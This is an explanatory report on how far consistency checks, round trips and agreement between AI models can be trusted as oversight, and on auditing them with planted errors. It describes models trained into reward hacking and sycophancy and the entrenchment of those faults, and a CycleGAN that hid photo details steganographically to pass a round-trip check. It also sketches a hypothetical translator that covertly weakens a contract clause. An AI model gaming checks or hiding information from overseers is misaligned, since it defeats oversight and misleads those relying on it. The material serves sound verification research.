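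This explains how a model can improve on questions that it usually gets wrong. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 hard test problems. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as chance variation would produce. The model hadn't trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on others.

The result describes individual training steps better than whole runs. After 20 steps of training with voting, the majority answer was right on 77.2% of a standard set of 500 problems, up from 74.7%. Training with correct answers raised this to 84.5%. The errors from successive steps also had a small shared direction, so they accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Wilson and colleagues trained only one model and stopped long before the point where Shafayat and colleagues saw a collapse. But Wilson and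 colleagues' theory fits that collapse, because giving the same answer to every question is an error that all questions share.

### Consistency training on misaligned models

Consistency can also strengthen bad behaviour in a model that already has it. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, fine-tuned open models to produce 108 versions that each had one of four faults:

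- Reward hacking, in which the model exploits flaws in the way someone scores its work.
- Emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving risky financial advice, causes harmful behaviour elsewhere.
- A spurious correlation, such as rating a restaurant by whether the review mentions its ambiance.
- Sycophancy, in which the model confirms a user's wrong answer, for example that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8.

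They then applied seven consistency methods. Five have the model generate its own training examples, for instance by keeping its most confident answer, rewriting a draft, or keeping answers that stay the same across formats. The other two use pairs of prompts, one plain and one with a cue that encourages the fault, such as the user's own guess. One trains the model to give the same answer to both prompts, and the other trains it to have the same activations on both.

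The table shows how often the fault became less common across all seven methods, and the average change in percentage points for the two methods that use pairs.

| Fault | Runs in which it became less common | Average change, matching answers | Average change, matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | −13.2 | +9.5 |
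| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The paired methods increased sycophancy in Africa and Mani's models because those models were often sycophantic even on plain prompts, and the training taught them to match those answers. Earlier researchers had used the paired methods to reduce sycophancy, but they started with ordinary models, whose answers to plain prompts were usually fine.

For methods that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score, Africa and Mani prove a condition for when a fault will grow. Let

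η(s) = P(the answer shows the fault | its score is s).

If η, the fault rate among answers with a given score, never falls as the score rises, keeping the highest-scoring answer makes the fault at least as common as before, and sampling more answers never makes it less common. If η never rises, the opposite holds. Suppose 40% of a model's answers flatter the user and the model is always more confident in those. If it keeps the most confident of three answers, it will flatter the user 1 − 0.6³ = 78% of the time. If it is always less confident in the flattering answers, that falls to 0.4³ = 6%. An overseer with a sample of labelled answers can plot η before training to see which case applies.

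However, selection did not explain most of the results. In most cases, η varied by less than ten points between low and high scores. Generating a single answer, which leaves nothing to select, reduced reward hacking about as much as choosing among several. Training a model on its own most likely answers also reduced reward hacking, by 7 points on average. This suggests that much of the benefit came from training on the model's own text rather than from the consistency check.

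Training on the model's own most likely answers left sycophancy almost unchanged, but keeping the most confident answer raised it by about 4 points, and rewriting a draft raised it by about 8. Africa and Mani think sycophancy responded differently from reward hacking because flattery is a stable habit. The sycophantic answers all followed much the same pattern of confirmation and praise, while the reward hacks varied widely. Pressure to be consistent would then reinforce the flattery and disrupt the hacks.

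These results come from models with faults that researchers had planted, and some don't carry over to other models. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B became much more sycophantic, but the version already trained as an assistant hardly changed. In a few runs with 70-billion-parameter models, consistency training increased reward hacking. Consistency training also made models give more help with harmful requests, a side effect unrelated to the planted faults. On a separate test of such requests, where 0 means no harmful help, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. A developer who measured only reward hacking could have concluded that the training had made the model safer.

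### The map that contained a photograph

Training a model on round-trip consistency can also teach it to hide information. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler found this in a CycleGAN trained to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back (*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, 2017).

The maps looked normal, but the photographs rebuilt from them were more accurate than the visible content of the maps could explain. Small dark marks on a white roof were missing from the map but reappeared in the right places in the rebuilt photograph. When the researchers increased the map's contrast, they found a faint, fine-grained pattern in areas that had looked plain. The first network had encoded the missing details in the map as tiny variations in colour, creating a hidden channel that the second network had learned to decode. Adding a little noise to the map, too weak to matter to a person, made the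 rebuilt photograph much worse.

The second network relied so heavily on the pattern that the researchers could add a barely visible one to a map and make the network produce a photograph of a different place.

Nobody designed the code that hid details of the photograph in the map. The networks learned it because an ordinary map doesn't contain enough information to pass the round-trip check. A street map doesn't show parked cars, so two photographs of the same street on different days should produce the same map, and no network could rebuild both photographs from it. Networks that translated correctly would therefore be penalized on every round trip. Hiding the details let them meet both training goals, a realistic map and an accurate reconstruction.

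The same pressure would exist in translation. A translator trained on its round-trip score would lose points whenever it correctly translated "she" as the Finnish "hän", which can also mean "he", and the word came back as "he". It could avoid this by using one word order for "he" and another for "she". Once it had learned to do that, it could also write the Finnish for "should" where the contract has "must" and mark the difference with a comma. The supplier would get the original English back, but the buyer would read the weaker obligation and see nothing unusual about the comma.

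Altering the intermediate text before the backward step can expose some of these codes. For the map, the overseer could round every colour to the nearest one in the legend. For the contract, a different model could reword the Finnish, much as researchers paraphrased the explanations from natural language autoencoders. If the score drops sharply, the backward step was probably relying on something other than the meaning. As with those explanations, rewording wouldn't expose an error in the meaning, such as the swap of "buyer" and "supplier".

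## Shared errors, and how to measure what a check is worth

A model can make a shared error, meaning the same mistake in both steps of a check, even if nobody has trained it on that check. Suppose the supplier's contract promises "biweekly deliveries", meaning two a week. The model takes "biweekly" to mean every two weeks and writes "joka toinen viikko", Finnish for "every other week". Translating back, it chooses "biweekly" for that phrase, so the English matches the original. A second model may well make the same error, since most models have learned English from much the same texts.

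### The inverse crime

Applied mathematicians call a similar flaw in tests an "inverse crime". When they develop software that reconstructs an image from a scanner's measurements, they often try it on simulated measurements, because then they know the true image. They commit an inverse crime if they simulate the measurements with the same mathematical model that the software uses to reconstruct the image. The term comes from a textbook by Colton and Kress, and *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2004) quotes their warning that the simulation should have "no connection to the inverse solver".

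In a simplified version of one of Wirgin's examples, a density of x produces a scanner reading of x + 0.2x², but the software assumes that the reading is x. A density of 0.5 gives a real reading of 0.55, so the software reports a density 10% too high. If the developers simulate the reading with the software's own rule, they get 0.5, the software reports 0.5, and the test shows no error.

*EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, on imaging the body with electrical measurements, recommends simulating the data with an independent model, or at least using a much finer grid for the simulated body than the software uses. *AdjointFlow* (2026) takes a similar approach to testing a method that reconstructs objects from scattered waves. Its developers trained the method on data from one numerical solver and tested it on data from less precise ones.

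Wirgin argues that committing the inverse crime can still be useful. Suppose software has to locate a flat mirror from the reflection of a wave of one frequency. Positions half a wavelength apart give identical reflections, so the software finds many positions that fit, even with perfectly matched simulated data. From this, the developers learn that they also need to measure at a second frequency, which gives a different set of false positions.

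A round trip through a single model is also more informative when it fails than when it succeeds. If the model can't recover its own input, the overseer has found an error or an ambiguity. Success shows mainly that the model is consistent with itself.

### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even after Kim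 and colleagues accounted for company and architecture.

Random choice is a low baseline for agreement between models, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But two models are likely to agree on a tempting wrong answer, so an overseer who relies on agreement can still miss the error. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

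Accurate models also agree often simply because they are both right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. An existing measure called error consistency corrects for this:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models are actually both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their score is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* so that two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty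 doesn't explain most of the trend.

Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better and compared their decisions with reference labels. The table shows results on 400 pairs of responses. An error correlation of 0 means the judges' errors are unrelated, and 1 means they always err on the same pairs.

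| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The fourth column comes from a standard formula for n judges with average error correlation ρ:

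equivalent independent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The three models from different companies all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Some of this excess may come from wrong reference labels, since good judges would all appear to err on mislabeled pairs. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random hardly changed the correlation, but they report this for the weaker judges, whose many real errors would hide the effect of wrong labels.

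Unanimity can also be misleading. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous verdicts from nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Kohli estimates that the nine votes contain about as much information as two independent ones.

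### When two checks share errors

A simple formula shows what this does to a pair of checks. Suppose a wrong answer passes each check with probability p. In a share c of cases, the checks are completely dependent and always give the same result. In the rest, they are independent. The probability that a wrong answer passes both is

P(both pass | wrong) = cp + (1 − c)p².

The table uses p = 0.3 and an overseer who starts out 60% confident. It assumes that right answers always pass. The last column extends the formula to ten checks, replacing p² with p¹⁰.

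| Share of cases fully shared, c | Wrong answers that pass both | Confidence after two passes | Wrong answers that pass ten checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 94% | under 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 88% | 15% |
| 1 | 30% | 83% | 30% |

With c = 1, the second check adds nothing to the 83% from a single pass. With c = 0.5, more checks cannot bring the false pass rate below 15%, because in half the cases all the checks amount to a single test.

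Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact version for two models that may accept false claims at different rates, p₁ and p₂:

P(both accept | false) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

When the two rates are equal, this reduces to the simpler formula with c = ρ. The correlation must be calculated from false claims only, so the overseer can't directly use the figures for judges above, which cover all the judges' decisions.

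Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using linear probes to read each model's verdict from its activations. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly. This share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs.

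The formula helps explain why a more accurate checker may be worth more than a less similar one. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering each model's acceptance rate to 15% reduces that share to 6.8%.

Using a different model family seems to help more when a model checks another model's work. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had models judge solutions to problems in maths, logic and factual knowledge. Checking helped most when the solver and checker came from different families, and least when a model checked its own solutions. Checkers accepted more wrong solutions when their own solutions were similar to the solver's. Stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong solutions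 from their own family. In Gorbett and colleagues' test, the claims came from fixed datasets, so neither model was judging something it might have written. A round trip is closer to Lu and colleagues' setting, so an overseer should probably use a different family for the backward step if an equally good model is available.

Some shared errors can be detected without knowing any answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models to judge opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Suppose this happens on 6 of 100 pairs, and on 4 others both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. The overseer can be sure that the shared error rate is at least 6%, but cannot tell the other four pairs from pairs that both models judged correctly. Gorbett and colleagues prove that without known answers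 or further assumptions, nobody can rule out that every claim on which the two models agree is false.

### Planting errors

To find out how many wrong answers pass, the overseer needs some answers that they know are wrong. The supplier could pay a Finnish reader once, for an audit, instead of for every contract:

1. Collect 200 Finnish clauses that the reader has confirmed are correct.
2. Have the reader make a copy of each with one error, such as a weakened obligation or a changed date.
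3. Run the usual check on the altered clauses and count how many pass.
4. Run the same check on the unaltered clauses to measure false alarms.

If 60 of the 200 planted errors pass, the estimated false pass rate is 30%. The 95% interval is

0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200), or about 24% to 36%.

If 180 of the unaltered clauses also pass, the likelihood ratio of a pass is about 3. The interval for the false pass rate puts this ratio between 2.5 and 3.8, so a pass would raise a 60% prior to between 79% and 85%, which is precise enough for many decisions.

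Showing that a check is very reliable takes more planted errors. If none of the 200 passed, the supplier could be 95% confident only that the false pass rate was below about 1.5%. That is roughly the rate needed for a pass to raise confidence in an answer from 60% to 99%.

An average can also hide large differences between types of error. The 60 passes might consist of 5 out of 100 changed dates and 55 out of 100 weakened obligations. The check would be good at catching changed dates but poor at catching weakened obligations, so the supplier should report the two rates separately. If many of the clauses come from the same few contracts, the interval should be wider than the formula gives, because similar clauses tend to pass or fail together.

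The same audit can measure how much a second check adds. Suppose each check passes 60 of the planted errors, and 39 of the errors pass both. The joint rate is 19.5%, so

c = (0.195 − 0.3²) / (0.3 − 0.3²) = 0.5.

Researchers have validated several checks in this way, including Oksanen's back-translations of farm manuals, Clover's six-part test of programs and the blind readings of formal statements by Amster and colleagues. Amster and colleagues also list DriftBench, a set of Lean statements with planted changes of meaning, and ProofNetVerif, which instead contains labeled formal statements written by models. Planted errors are also useful for comparing reviewers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), language models caught many more inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did.

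### Mismatched controls

A mismatched control compares texts that don't belong together and counts how often they pass. The supplier's check ends with a comparison of two English texts. If a model makes that comparison, the supplier can give it the back-translation of clause 7 with the original of clause 12. Two hundred clauses give 39,800 such pairs, and nobody has to read Finnish to run the test. If many of the pairs pass, the comparison is too lenient.

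Unrelated clauses are easy to tell apart, so the supplier should also use near misses, such as the original of clause 7 with "must" changed to "should". Lek and colleagues used this kind of control to test descriptions of activations. Their example is a pair of texts, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge has to work out who lent the book from a description of the first text, and then from a description of the second. The score is

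log [ P(Alice | first description) / P(Alice | second description) ].

A description that mentions only that someone lent a book scores zero, because it fits both texts equally well. If the judge gives Alice 80% with the first description and 20% with the second, the score is log 4, or about 1.4.

A mismatched control also provides a baseline to subtract. In Denamganaï's test of activation descriptions, the right description scored only about five points above this baseline.

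These controls take less work than planting errors, but they test less. They would not reveal that the Finnish text has the wrong delivery schedule, because the returned English still contains "biweekly".

### Cases whose answers emerge later

For some questions, such as forecasts, the overseer can wait for the right answer. They should record which forecasts pass a check before the outcomes are known, and later count how many of the wrong forecasts passed. They should also avoid events that the model may have seen in training. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three companies' models on 568 questions with known outcomes, and many forecasts were close to 0% or 100%, which suggested that the models had already seen some of the answers.

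The three models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, but these are hard to interpret because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, even though neither had made a factual mistake.

Waiting works less well for contracts. People usually discover a mistranslated clause only if it causes a dispute, so most wrong translations that passed the check would never be counted, and the measured false pass rate would be too low.

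### Changing the steps

The overseer can also try to make shared errors less likely, then repeat the audit to see whether fewer planted errors pass. Changing the wording of a prompt may achieve little, since Hossain and colleagues found that judges' errors were as strongly correlated across two prompt styles as within each. Mixing strong and weak models lowered the correlation more, to an average of only 0.07 between the frontier judges and the small open ones. But the weaker models also make more errors, and in the table above, adding them made the vote less accurate than that of the three best models alone.

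Converting a text into a different representation can expose errors that rewording it leaves hidden. For example, the supplier could give the Finnish delivery clause to a fresh session and ask for the dates of the first four deliveries, instead of asking for an English translation. If the reply lists dates two weeks apart, the supplier will see the mistake immediately. This works even if the second model also misunderstands "biweekly", because the check no longer uses that word.

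### Do the measured rates carry over?

The main objection to planting errors is that they may be easier to catch than the errors a model makes on its own, especially on hard questions. Cohen and colleagues' cross-examinations support this, because ChatGPT accepted its genuine mistakes more often than the false answers it had invented on request.

Two results on formal statements point in the same direction. Amster and colleagues' blind translation had a higher average accuracy than direct comparison on planted errors. But they also cite a test called Mathesis, which used Lean statements written by models and labelled by hand. In that test, a round trip had an F1 score of 0.65, compared with 0.85 for another method. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms. The two tests used different models and methods, so the kind of error may not be why the results differ.

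*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on whether a checker's error rates carry over from one solver to another. In the study, 15 models checked one another's solutions. On the same set of maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B passed 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak solver, and 83% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger solver. Even if every right solution passed, the likelihood ratio of a pass would be about 3.1 for the weak solver and 1.2 for the strong one. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B are from the same family, which may have raised the second rate, but nearly all the checkers tended to pass more wrong solutions from stronger solvers.

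Zhou and colleagues think this is because weak models often contradict themselves, while strong models tend to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it. A planted error may resemble a weak model's mistakes in this respect, since changing one line of a correct solution usually makes that line contradict the rest.

Zhou and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a problem's difficulty and the share of wrong solutions that passed, which weakens the objection. The checker did reject correct solutions more often on harder problems, in many cases because it had worked out its own wrong answer and compared the solution with that. All of these problems had known answers, so the study can't show what happens on questions that nobody can answer.

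Rates may not carry over between subjects either. Lu and colleagues found that checking improved results more in maths and logic than on questions of factual knowledge. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims among those that two models had both accepted. It ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time on data like its training data, but only about 65% of the time on other datasets (guessing would give 50%).

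Better planted errors would help. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes a way to measure how realistic they are. The researchers cut off a model's faulty solution just before its first wrong step, generated 10,000 artificial errors at that point, and found the model's actual error among them in 95% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. Yet training on such errors did not teach models to correct themselves. Finding a model's error among 10,000 artificial ones also doesn't mean that an audit of 200 would include it at a realistic frequency.

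An overseer can avoid much of this problem by using the model's real mistakes. The supplier could have the model translate 500 clauses, ask the Finnish reader to mark the wrong ones, and run the check on those. A good model may make only 20 or 30 errors, which would leave a wide interval, but they are the kind of errors the check needs to catch. The supplier would have to repeat this after switching models. Kim and colleagues likewise recommend using known answers to calibrate each combination of model and judge separately.

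For questions harder than any in the audit, the overseer can still calculate how much the confidence gained from a pass depends on the rate at which wrong answers pass the check. At the supplier's measured rate of 30%, a pass raises confidence from 60% to 82%. If the real rate were 60%, a pass would raise confidence only to 69%, and at the 83% that Zhou and colleagues found for a strong solver, only to 62%. If the supplier would sign the contract at 82% confidence but not at 69%, the test with planted errors isn't enough to decide, and someone who knows Finnish should read the Finnish text.
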